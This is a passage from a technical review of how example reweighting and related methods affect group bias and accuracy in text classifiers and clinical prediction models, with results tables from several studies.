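Even when weights affect a model, they may not do so in the way developers want. Giving rare groups more weight slightly lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy, while group DRO with early stopping raised it by about 11 percentage points. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues also construct a simple case in which fixed weights cannot match group DRO. With two training examples, any fixed weights leave one of them with a loss of 1.0, while group DRO keeps both losses at or below 0.6. Such cases can occur because a neural network's loss can have several separate low points.

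Early stopping also conflicts with Tu and colleagues' finding that BERT keeps learning from counterexamples after its average accuracy levels off. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's analysis suggests that the weights ease this conflict by making rare classes faster to learn. However, neither their theory nor Stromberg and colleagues' theory covers a language model in which every parameter changes.

The number of passes is also only a rough guide, because a large pretrained model may fit a few hundred examples quickly. The training loss on the heavily weighted examples is a better guide. With logistic loss, an example's pull on its own score is *w*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. At *p* = 0.5, a harmless comment containing "gay" has a pull of 1.06 and a toxic one has a pull of 0.085. Once *p* reaches 0.999 for both, the pulls fall to 0.002 and 0.0002, and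 further training with the same weights will change little.

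## Experiments with weighted training

Weighted training usually narrows the gaps between groups in text classifiers, but it seldom closes them. Some of the largest reductions are in small networks with little pretraining. Results for fine-tuned language models are more mixed and depend on which features the weights balance and how researchers measure the gap.

### Small networks for toxic and sexist comments

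Guanhua Zhang and colleagues tested their weights on the 159,686 Wikipedia comments, the 1.8 million comments of Jigsaw Toxicity, and Sexist Tweets, a set of 12,097 tweets that experts had labelled as sexist or normal. For the Wikipedia comments they trained a three-layer convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. For the other two datasets they trained a one-layer LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time. None of these classifiers was a fine-tuned language model. The only pretrained part was the input, GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence.

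The team used FPED and FNED on template sentences to measure gaps, and AUC (also called AUROC) to measure overall performance. They also compared weighting with adding data until the identity terms were balanced across labels. This required 2,723 gender-swapped tweets, 4,620 extra Wikipedia comments, and 15,249 extra comments for Jigsaw.

| Dataset | Training | FPED | FNED | AUC, templates | AUC, ordinary test set |
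|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist Tweets | Ordinary | 0.147 | 0.204 | 0.673 | 0.920 |
| | Weighted | 0.057 | 0.086 | 0.686 | 0.897 |
| | Added data | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.651 | 0.911 |
| Wikipedia comments | Ordinary | 7.413 | 3.673 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| | Weighted | 4.798 | 2.491 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| | Added data | 5.294 | 3.073 | 0.960 | 0.959 |
| Jigsaw Toxicity | Ordinary | 3.088 | 3.317 | 0.993 | 0.928 |
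| | Weighted | 0.085 | 2.538 | 0.999 | 0.922 |
| | Added data | 0.180 | 3.111 | 0.999 | 0.928 |

Weighting reduced bias about as well as adding data did, and it needed no new comments. The fall in FNED on Jigsaw was the only change that was not statistically significant. On the Wikipedia comments, FPED was still 4.8 over 50 identity terms, which means that the false positive rate for a term differed from the overall rate by almost ten percentage points on average.

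The 97% fall in FPED on Jigsaw mostly reflects a general fall in false alarms rather than near-equal rates across terms. The overall false positive rate on the templates dropped from 3.5% to 0.1%. If each of the 50 terms has the same number of template sentences, FPED cannot exceed 100 times the overall rate, because no term's rate can be below zero and the differences above and below the average must balance. That maximum was about 3.5 before weighting and 0.1 afterwards. FPED was close to it both times, so the few remaining false alarms were still concentrated on certain terms. The improvement is still real, since the rate of missed abuse also fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.1%.

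The tweet experiments also included a small test of where the bias came from. When the team replaced the GloVe vectors with a version from which earlier researchers had removed gender associations, FPED fell to 0.049 without weights. Adding weights lowered it to 0.007, so both the pretrained vectors and the labelled tweets evidently contributed to the gap. However, the combination had the lowest AUC on ordinary tweets among the weighted and ordinary models, at 0.881. None of the networks recognized sexism in the templates well.

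### What a fall in accuracy means when the test set is biased

Weighting lowered AUC on the ordinary test sets of all three datasets by 0.004 to 0.023. The classifiers may have become worse at recognizing abuse, but a classifier also scores lower when it stops using a spurious cue, because a test set usually comes from the same collection as the training data and has the same bias.

Suppose a comment contains the word "gay" and the classifier cannot tell from the other words whether it is abusive. In the Wikipedia collection, 57.4% of comments with this word are toxic. If the unclear comments are toxic at the same rate, flagging them is right 57.4% of the time and letting them pass is right 42.6% of the time. In the fairer distribution that the weights aim for, only 9.6% of comments with this word are toxic, so letting the unclear ones pass is right 90.4% of the time. Switching from flagging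 these comments to letting them pass therefore lowers accuracy on them by about 15 percentage points in the original distribution and raises it by about 81 in the fairer one.

Comments containing the word "gay" make up 0.5% of the collection, so changing only the predictions for them can lower overall accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. A larger drop must come from other cues or from damage to the model, for example because unequal weights reduce the effective number of training examples. Researchers can check for such damage by measuring accuracy on texts without the cue.

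Researchers can also test the model on data without the bias, as Guanhua Zhang and colleagues did in their 2019 study of sentence pairs. They trained an LSTM on the Quora question pairs, with fixed GloVe vectors as input. They weighted the examples to remove the link between the label and the frequency and pairing of the questions. The weights ranged from 0.51 to almost 5,000. To keep training stable, the team drew examples with probability proportional to their weight instead of multiplying the loss by the weight.

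| Test data | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Quora test set | 83.97% | 82.90% |
| Quora test set with the same kind of weights | 78.76% | 80.11% |
| Questions paired with themselves | 89.46% | 92.62% |
| SICK, another dataset | 64.95% | 66.05% |
| MSRP, another dataset | 51.94% | 56.77% |

The weighted model did worse only on the test set that shares the bias. Comparing questions with themselves shows the bias especially clearly, because the two always mean the same. The ordinary model still tended to give lower scores to questions that appeared only once in the dataset, although its input included only their words, not their frequency.

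The weighted test set is weaker evidence because it favours the property that the weighted training was meant to produce. The weighting does remove most of the bias from the test set. A classifier that used only the frequency and pairing clues fell from about 80% accuracy to 54.4%, close to the 51.6% that comes from always giving the more common answer. On MSRP, both models scored below the roughly 66% that this strategy would get, so the five-point improvement there does not make the weighted model useful. The study is good evidence that a small fall in accuracy can accompany a better model, but it does not show that every fall is harmless.

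### African American English in BERT classifiers

Full fine-tuning of a language model is a harder test of reweighting. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media*, fine-tuned BERT-base on two collections of tweets. One has 19,697 tweets labelled "racism", "sexism" or "neither", and the other has 24,783 labelled "hate", "offensive" or "neither". They aimed to make the classifiers less likely to treat African American English as abuse.

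The weights do not target the dialect itself. They target pairs of neighbouring words that occur mostly in one class. If *b*ⱼ(*c*) is the weighted share of tweets with word pair *j* that belong to class *c*, the method gives each tweet a weight of 1 + α and chooses the α values that minimize

Σⱼ max *b*ⱼ(*c*) + λ‖α‖²,

where the maximum is over the classes. The first term is smallest when each word pair is spread evenly over the classes. The second keeps the weights close to 1.

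The researchers tested the classifiers on 10,000 tweets in language typical of African American users and 10,000 in language typical of white users. The tweets came from a collection that another team had sorted using census data. The table gives the average probability that the classifiers assigned to each abusive class.

| Class | African American English, before | White-aligned English, before | African American English, after | White-aligned English, after | Ratio, before and after |
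|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 4.9% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 10.6, 3.7 |
| Sexism | 16.2% | 5.5% | 23.5% | 9.2% | 2.9, 2.6 |
| Hate | 5.8% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 2.2, 1.4 |
| Offensive | 36.0% | 14.3% | 19.3% | 10.6% | 2.5, 1.8 |

All four ratios fell, and Mozafari and colleagues conclude that weighting reduced racial bias. For sexism, that conclusion depends on using a ratio, because the weighted classifier assigned the label more often to both groups and the difference between them grew from 10.7 to 14.3 percentage points. For the other three classes, both the ratio and the difference fell. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the figures show how often the classifiers flag each group but not how often they are wrong.

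Substantial gaps remained after reweighting. Mozafari and colleagues point to a possible cause in words that are slurs in some settings but ordinary in African American English, one of which was thirty times as common in the tweets in that dialect. They also suspect that BERT's pretraining contributed, but did not test this.

Overall performance fell more than it did in the small networks. The average F1 score dropped from 81 to 78 on the first collection and from 91 to 86 on the second. The researchers attribute this to the test sets sharing phrases with the training sets. That is plausible, because the original collectors found many of the tweets by searching for particular terms, including the hashtag of an Australian cooking show that had attracted sexist tweets. But the team did not test the weighted model on labelled tweets without those phrases, so some of the five-point drop may be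 a real loss in performance.

### Weights for nine kinds of target

Weights can also make up for a shortage of examples about certain groups. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined twelve datasets into one of 46,781 English texts, about 70% of which attack or stereotype a group. They fine-tuned six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to identify the target: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status or physical appearance. The groups are the people a text is about, not its authors.

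One set of weights compensated for how rarely some targets appear, and another for the imbalance between biased and unbiased texts. The table's first two result columns give the largest difference between any two targets, and the last two concern the simpler decision of whether a text is biased at all.

| Model | Gap in miss rate, points | Gap in false positive rate, points | Unbiased texts flagged | F1 |
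|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 49.0 → 18.5 | 3.2 → 5.4 | 29.9% → 32.8% | 90.8 → 92.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 30.7 → 19.2 | 2.9 → 5.2 | 22.1% → 32.5% | 91.2 → 93.0 |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 31.2 → 20.8 | 3.0 → 4.0 | 20.3% → 22.5% | 92.7 → 93.8 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 46.5 → 25.8 | 2.6 → 5.3 | 22.3% → 25.3% | 92.0 → 93.5 |
| GPT-2-large | 48.3 → 27.1 | 3.1 → 7.8 | 29.5% → 55.0% | 89.4 → 89.8 |
| GPT-2-XL | 36.7 → 30.0 | 3.8 → 6.0 | 25.3% → 42.6% | 90.1 → 91.2 |

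In every model, the gap in miss rate shrank, F1 rose, and the classifier raised more false alarms. The rise in F1 overstates the benefit of this trade because F1 doesn't count unbiased texts that are correctly passed. If 70% of the test texts are biased, as in the whole collection, GPT-2-large's accuracy fell from about 83% to 81% even though its F1 rose. Most ordinary text is not an attack on anyone, so a filter that flags more than half of unbiased texts would be of little use for cleaning a corpus. The unbiased texts in the collection include comments that object to prejudice, such as one complaining that people assume every black person is a criminal.

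The false alarms follow from how this kind of weight works. Suppose the true probability that a text targets a certain group is *p*, and training multiplies the loss on texts that do target it by α. A model that fits the weighted data well will then give the probability

α*p* / (α*p* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2 and α = 5, the result is 0.56, so the model flags a text that is probably harmless. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging from 0.5 to 1/(1 + α), or 0.17. Setting a separate threshold for each target might therefore achieve much of the improvement in the miss rate without retraining. A fair test of the weights would include that option. The results also come from only one training run per setting, and the published error margins cover only the choice of test texts.

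### Balancing thousands of words at once

The experiments described so far balanced a short list of identity terms, some phrases or a few groups. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested whether weights could remove almost every link between a single word and a label, using tasks where no word should predict the answer by itself. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like those in MNLI, 2,368 of the 2,381 training examples containing "nobody" are contradictions, although the word's presence alone should not indicate whether one sentence follows from the other.

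They looked for weights *q*ᵢ such that, for every word that appeared at least 100 times,

(total weight of examples with the word and label *y*) / (total weight of examples with the word) = 1/*K*,

where *K* is the number of labels. With thousands of words that overlap in the same sentences, no exact solution is likely. The team therefore minimized the sum of the squared differences between the two sides. They wrote each weight as *q*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*z*), which keeps all weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

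The table shows how far the labels were from balance before and after weighting, measured as the average difference in a label's share. The last column comes from 200 random pairs of neighbouring words, which the weights did not target.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Imbalance for single words | Imbalance for word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
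| QQP (the Quora question pairs) | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 → 0.084 | not reported |

On MNLI, which had little imbalance to begin with, the method made matters worse, and the team left it out of the later experiments.

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each of the other datasets, three times with ordinary training and three times with weights. Validation accuracy differed by only about a point. To measure bias, they chose the 50 words most strongly linked to each label and divided the test examples containing those words into two sets, one where the label is the usual one for the word and one where it is not. A model that relies on the words should be more accurate on the first set. The team calculated a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model's errors were scattered at random over both sets.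 A very small *p*-value is strong evidence of bias.

| Dataset | RoBERTa-large, ordinary | RoBERTa-large, weighted | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻²³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QQP | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for QNLI; about 10⁻⁶³⁸ for QQP | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for QNLI; about 10⁻⁷⁶² for QQP |
| QNLI | 0.006 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 | see above | see above |

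A *p*-value measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the accuracy gap, but because Serrano and colleagues used the same test examples throughout, the corresponding *z*-scores (how many standard deviations a result is from chance) are roughly proportional to that gap. For RoBERTa-large, the average *z*-score fell from about 10.7 to 7.6 on SNLI and from about 9.4 to 6.0 on QQP. By this rough estimate, weighting removed about a third of the bias on each dataset, although one of the three QQP runs hardly improved.

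As a control for pretraining, Serrano and colleagues trained the LSTMs from scratch, with word vectors also learned only from the task data. Strong bias remained after weighting on all three datasets, so it cannot all come from a pretraining corpus. On QQP the evidence of bias became stronger, although the team describes a general weakening. They trained only one LSTM per setting, so this reversal may be due to chance.

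QNLI was the exception. LSTMs trained on it were clearly biased, but RoBERTa-large showed only weak signs of bias with ordinary training and none with weighted training. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that pretraining helps models learn from the counterexamples already in the data. Pretraining can reduce a model's reliance on a spurious cue as well as introduce one.

### Why balancing the words was not enough

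Serrano and colleagues suggest several reasons why bias remained. The examples with unusual labels may be of lower quality, and they are also less varied, which reweighting cannot change. Of the 2,381 examples with "nobody", 2,368 are contradictions, so the other 13 would have to carry two-thirds of the total weight to balance the three labels. If no other word affected the weights, each of the 13 would count about 364 times as much as a contradiction, and the effective sample size would fall from 2,381 to about 29.

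Their main explanation is that the links between labels and word pairs grew stronger. A model could learn the label from the pairs and so behave as if it had learned it from the single words. The figures do not settle this, because they show how strongly word pairs predict a label but not whether it is the label that their words originally predicted. Very unequal weights can also make the labels of a rare word pair look lopsided by chance, since a few heavily weighted examples dominate. On QNLI, the bias in RoBERTa-large disappeared even though the imbalance for word pairs grew.

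Two other causes are possible. The team fine-tuned for 15 passes through the data, several times as many as usual, which gives the weighting more time to lose its effect. Labelling errors in the test set may also account for some of the measured gap. Mislabelled examples will often have an unusual label for their words, and the test will count even an unbiased model's answers to them as wrong.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in language models. Their results show that a classifier can be biased even when word counts are balanced. However, the weights reduced the bias on two datasets and left no clear sign of it on the third, so the results do not show that changing the data is futile.

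### A second round of training on difficult examples

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, fine-tuned models on all the data and then again on only the difficult examples, rather than weighting examples throughout training. This amounts to giving every other example a weight of zero in the second round. The method also doesn't require researchers to identify the spurious cue in advance.

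The method has three steps:

1. Train a simple model that ignores word order, and record after each pass which training examples it classifies correctly.
2. Collect the "forgettable" examples, which the simple model either never learns or learns and later gets wrong.
3. Fine-tune BERT on the full dataset for three passes, then on the forgettable examples for three more at a lower learning rate.

A simple model tends to rely on spurious cues, so it fails on many examples that contradict them. Of the 392,703 examples in MNLI, 63,390 were forgettable for the simple model. Among these, unlike in the full dataset, sentence pairs with the answer "yes" shared fewer words on average than the other pairs.

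| BERT-base, training data | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 84.4% | 62.9% | 90.9% | 34.5% |
| All examples, then forgettable ones | 83.1% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 48.8% |
| All examples, then 63,390 random ones | 84.3% | 63.6% | not reported | not reported |

The second round raised accuracy on both tests designed to defeat the word-overlap cue, HANS and PAWS, and lowered accuracy on the ordinary test sets by one or two points. The control with random examples rules out extra training as the reason for the gain on HANS. On FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.1% on the ordinary test set and from 57.7% to 61.0% on a test set without the dataset's bias. Larger models also benefited, with XLNet-large, another pretrained model, rising from 48.4% to 65.2% on PAWS.

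Part of the gain on HANS comes from a change in threshold. Ordinary BERT could separate many of the pairs correctly, but only with an extremely high threshold for "yes". After the second round, the usual threshold of 0.5 worked best. On PAWS, BERT-base still did worse than chance, which agrees with Tu and colleagues' evidence that this pattern needs many more counterexamples.

Ordinary weighting gave similar results. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues list an earlier BERT model that scored 83.5% on MNLI and 69.2% on HANS. It was trained with higher weights on examples that were hard for a deliberately biased model. The main advantage of the two-round method is that it does not require building a model of the bias first. This advantage is limited because the second round did not help on several other difficult test sets, including one that removes examples solvable from the second sentence alone.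 Accuracy on that set improved, from 76.5% to 78.0%, only when the simple model was restricted to the second sentence.

Training on difficult examples can correct a model that has already learned the task, but it works poorly without the first round of training. BERT trained only on the forgettable examples from the simple model scored 68.2% on MNLI, compared with 79.9% when trained on the same number of random examples.

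### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

A second round of training takes less compute if it replaces only the last layer of the fine-tuned model with a new one, trained on data the developers set aside. Some earlier studies found that this raised worst-group accuracy even when the new data were not balanced between groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

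The researchers used BERT-base on two text datasets and an image network on two image datasets. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxicity, and the cue is any mention of a demographic group. In MNLI, the cue is a negation word, which often accompanies a contradiction. They varied the size of the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the larger ones, separately for the original training data and the new data, while keeping the total amount of data constant.

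Retraining helped substantially only when the new data were better balanced than the original, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining was close to that of a model whose full training data had the same balance as the new data. The benefit therefore comes mostly from the balance of the new data rather than from retraining itself. The researchers had first suspected a different cause, that training squeezes each class into a tight cluster dominated by its largest group, but they found no strong evidence of such clusters within normal training times.

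The same explanation covers methods that never use group labels. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives each example in the new data a weight proportional to

e^(−γ*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label. (A further factor balances the classes.) With γ = 4, an example with *p* = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with *p* = 0.9. Since the model fails most often on the rare groups, these weights make the groups more equal without naming them.

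On MNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. When Hill and colleagues used the dataset's natural group sizes, ordinary training did better than any version of last-layer retraining. Where last-layer retraining does work, developers need group labels only for the data they set aside, and the new layer can correct for poorly chosen class weights in the first round.

### When a group's share of the data matters

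Balancing is based on the assumption that a model will do better on a group if it is trained on more examples from that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on one text dataset, CivilComments, and three image datasets. They kept the number of fine-tuning examples constant and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

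On the three real-world datasets (the fourth was a set of coloured digits), the fitted slopes suggest that changing the fine-tuning data from no examples of a group to only that group raised accuracy on it by up to about 14 percentage points. A model for chest X-rays did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, while a model for skin lesions was almost ten points less accurate on pictures from a source absent from its fine-tuning data. None of the usual explanations reliably predicted which groups would benefit, including how rare a group was in the earlier training data and how badly the starting model performed on it.

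Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of weighting depends on how differently the pretrained model represents the two groups. The reasoning is simplest for a frozen encoder. Among texts with the same label, let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event defined by the encoder's output. A correct prediction by a classifier trained on that output is one such event, so the classifier's recall for the two groups can differ by at most ε, whatever data or example weights it was trained with. If ε is 0.03, no weighting can create or remove a recall gap of more than three percentage points.

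In their experiments, groups that were further apart in the model's representations tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data. Their theorem covers only retraining of the last layer, and they describe their evidence of a causal link as preliminary. By the same reasoning, balancing is more likely to matter for comments that name a group, which the encoder easily separates from other comments, than for a trait that barely shows in writing.

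### Weighted and ordinary training compared

The table lists one or two results from each study that compared ordinary training with weighted training or with a second round of training on selected examples. The gaps are on different scales, so only their direction and proportional change are comparable across studies.

| Study | Model | Target of the weights | Change in gap or bias test | Change in overall score |
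|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanhua Zhang and colleagues, Jigsaw | LSTM | Identity groups and comment length | FPED 3.088 → 0.085 | AUC 0.928 → 0.922 |
| Guanhua Zhang and colleagues, Sexist Tweets | LSTM | Gender words | FPED 0.147 → 0.057 | AUC 0.920 → 0.897 |
| Guanhua Zhang and colleagues, Quora pairs | LSTM | Frequency and pairing of questions | Accuracy on identical questions 89.5% → 92.6% | Accuracy 84.0% → 82.9% |
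| Mozafari and colleagues, second collection | BERT-base | Word pairs linked to a class | Ratio for "offensive" 2.5 → 1.8 | F1 91 → 86 |
| Majumdar and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Nine kinds of target, and biased against unbiased texts | Gap in miss rate 30.7 → 19.2 points | F1 91.2 → 93.0 |
| Serrano and colleagues, SNLI and QQP | RoBERTa-large | About 4,000 words per dataset | Roughly one-third smaller, estimated from *p*-values | Accuracy changed by about 1 point |
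| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, MNLI | BERT-base | Forgettable examples, in a second round | HANS accuracy 62.9% → 70.5% | Accuracy 84.4% → 83.1% |

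## How reweighting can move errors to other groups

A gap between two groups can shrink because a model improves for one group or because it gets worse for the other. The average score may hardly change in either case, so it does not show which group is worse off. Most of the direct evidence comes from conventional prediction models that use tables of numbers and categories instead of text.

### A simulation with known risks

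In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated people whose true risk of an event, such as an illness, was known. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population, and group B made up the rest. The event affected 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A, and 10% of group B in every case. For each of the six combinations, they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people. They trained six classifiers with and without weights: two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network.

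A person in group *g* with outcome *y* had the weight *P*(*y*) / *P*(*y*|*g*), the same formula Guanhua Zhang and colleagues used for identity terms.

When the event was equally common in both groups, the weights made almost no difference. Otherwise, they narrowed the gap in miss rates partly by raising the miss rate in the group where the event was more common. The table shows this increase for logistic regression.

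| Group with the higher prevalence | Prevalence in this group and the other | Rise in its miss rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 13.5%, 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% (group A) | 13.5%, 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% (group B) | 10%, 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% of the population | 10%, 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

In the first row, the minority's miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. This increase accounts for about three-quarters of the reduction in the gap between the groups, which fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. In a population of 10,000, the model would miss about 16 more cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier.

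Even the model's accuracy within the minority group would hide most of the change. For every 10,000 members of the group, the model flagged 154 fewer people. It missed 82 more cases but raised about 72 fewer false alarms, so total errors rose by only about 10.

The harm from weighting depended on the classifier. For a minority with the higher prevalence, weighting raised the miss rate by 3.9 points (gradient boosting) to 6.2 points (one of the logistic regressions). The decision tree had almost no gap between groups before weighting, which created a 4.3-point gap.

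Small groups are affected most because the weights pull every group towards the overall prevalence, which is always closer to that of the larger group. For a logistic regression that has group membership as an input, the weights change the predicted log-odds by

logit *P*(*y* = 1) − logit *P*(*y* = 1|*g*), where logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

The minority in the first row has a prevalence of 13.5%, compared with 10.7% overall, so the change is −0.26. This has the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging its members from 50% to about 57%. For the majority in the last row, the equivalent threshold is only about 52%.

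The same mechanism helps a minority group that has the lower prevalence. In that case, weighting cut the minority's miss rate by 11.2 points and raised the majority's by 2.0 points.

### When true cases are missing from the records

The simulated labels were accurate, but Ionescu and colleagues point out that weighting may correct harm instead of causing it if a group's true cases are under-recorded. Suppose 13.5% of a minority has an illness but only half of these cases are recorded, giving a recorded prevalence of 6.75%. If the minority is 20% of the population and the majority's rate is 10%, weighting raises the minority's prevalence in the data to 9.35%, which is closer to the true 13.5% but still too low.

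The effect of reweighting can depend on the labels, as a study of postpartum depression shows. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) used records of 19,430 patients from a Los Angeles hospital that screens everyone after delivery. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities were more likely than non-Hispanic white patients to screen positive, and the unweighted models' average miss rate was 18.4 percentage points lower for them. After weighting, it was 1.8 points higher for them than for white patients. Wong and colleagues warn that weighting can introduce a new bias against some groups. Their reported averages do not show how much of this change came from missing more cases among minority patients and how much from detecting more among white patients.

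Models trained on recorded diagnoses instead of screening results have predicted a higher risk of postpartum depression for white women than for Black women. Wong and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to diagnosis and treatment. The same weighting formula would therefore push predictions for the same illness in opposite directions, depending on whether the labels came from diagnoses or screening. *Preparing for the bedside*, which concerns another model of this kind, notes that the rates in its records probably reflect treatment rather than prevalence.

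The same problem could arise with the toxic-comment data. If "gay" is also common in abusive comments where the filter will be used, a model trained with the weights may miss more abuse aimed at gay people.

### Postoperative pain and two attributes at once

Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, studied 14,263 orthopaedic surgery patients at one Florida hospital. They predicted whether a patient's average pain on the day after surgery would exceed 4 out of 10. They used CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, rather than a language model. Its inputs included age, insurance and diagnosis.

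The team divided a performance measure for one group by the same measure for a reference group, and counted ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. The equal opportunity ratio, which compares recall, was 0.91 for patients who did not speak English relative to those who did. Weighting the data by language raised it to 1.35, outside the fair range.

The new gap favoured patients who did not speak English. Their false positive rate fell from 0.84 to 0.29 times that of English speakers, and their accuracy rose from 0.96 to 1.30 times. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, a recall ratio of 1.35 means that recall for English speakers was at most 74%, down from 82%. The model therefore missed more cases of severe pain among English speakers, who made up 98.4% of patients.

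These figures are uncertain because only 229 patients did not speak English, and 109 of them had low pain. The change is also surprisingly large. The formula from the simulation would give these patients weights of only 0.82 or 1.16, and everyone else a weight of almost exactly 1. Davoudi and colleagues say they based the weights on the number of patients in each group, so their weights may have been much more extreme.

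Weighting by neighbourhood deprivation reduced bias on that attribute but worsened bias by race. Without weights, the false positive rate for patients who were not white was 1.36 times that for white patients, which was outside the fair range. The ratio of the shares flagged in the two groups was 1.22, just inside it. After weighting by deprivation, both ratios were outside the range, though a small change could have been enough to push the second over the limit.

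An invented example with 240 patients shows how this can happen. High pain is twice as common in deprived neighbourhoods (80 of 120 patients) as in affluent ones (40 of 120), but equally common in races A and B (60 of 120 each). Reweighting balances the neighbourhoods by giving a weight of 0.75 to patients with their neighbourhood's more common outcome and 1.5 to the others.

| Neighbourhood and race | High pain, low pain | Weighted high pain, weighted low pain |
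|---|---|---|
| Deprived, race A | 52, 36 | 39, 54 |
| Deprived, race B | 28, 4 | 21, 6 |
| Affluent, race A | 8, 24 | 12, 18 |
| Affluent, race B | 32, 56 | 48, 42 |

Each neighbourhood now has a weighted total of 60 patients with high pain and 60 with low pain. But the share with high pain has fallen from 50% to 41% in race A and risen to 59% in race B. The races were balanced before only because two patterns cancelled out. More patients of race A lived in deprived neighbourhoods, but within each type of neighbourhood they had high pain less often. Weighting removed only the first pattern.

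Weighting each combination of neighbourhood and race separately would balance both attributes. The four race B patients with low pain in deprived neighbourhoods would then each count four times, and the effective sample size for their combination would fall from 32 to 14. With more attributes, many combinations have no patients. The seven attributes that Davoudi and colleagues studied have 432 combinations, with an average of about 33 patients each.

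Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, measured how common such side effects are. They tested 11 methods on five tabular datasets with four types of model. When they weighted the data for one attribute, fairness on the other fell in 49.2% of comparisons, about as often as if the direction of change were random. The fall was statistically significant and large in only 2.5%. The averages across all 11 methods were 57.5% and 29.1%, so weighting was one of the safer choices. Weighting for both attributes together narrowed the largest gap between groups defined by the two attributes in 90% of comparisons.

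Weighting for several groups at once can still fail to improve fairness for one of them. In *FairReweighing* (2025), weighting for three ethnic groups together improved fairness with respect to the Black and white shares of a community's population, but not with respect to the Asian share.

### When one cue offsets another

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how removing one spurious cue can hurt a group when another cue remains. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence about a harmless comment. The content counts 1 towards "harmless", an identity term counts 1.5 towards "toxic", and a polite style counts 1 towards "harmless". The total favours "harmless" by 0.5. If developers remove the link between style and label, the total favours "toxic" by 0.5, and the classifier now mislabels the comment.

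Alavi proves that, in a simple linear model, removing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can make individual groups worse. A comment with the same identity term and a rude style, for example, was already on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The proof covers edits that remove a cue completely, whereas weights often leave part of it in place. When Alavi edited half of the training examples in a simulation, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

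### Evidence from language models

The most direct test in a fine-tuned language model comes from *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026). Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 online comments. He gave every combination of identity and label the same total weight, except that no comment could count more than 50 times. The table shows the error rate on comments mentioning each group, minus the error rate on comments mentioning no group.

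| Group mentioned | Test comments | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 19.9 points | 21.7 points |
| Black | 146 | 16.7 points | 22.8 points |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 16.5 points | 12.6 points |
| Muslim | 247 | 9.3 points | 6.9 points |
| Male | 506 | 5.1 points | 5.9 points |
| Christian | 474 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Female | 566 | 3.6 points | 4.1 points |

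The gap shrank for three groups and grew for four. Most of these changes are too small to rely on. Even the largest change, for comments mentioning Black people, amounts to about nine comments if the error rate on other comments stayed the same.

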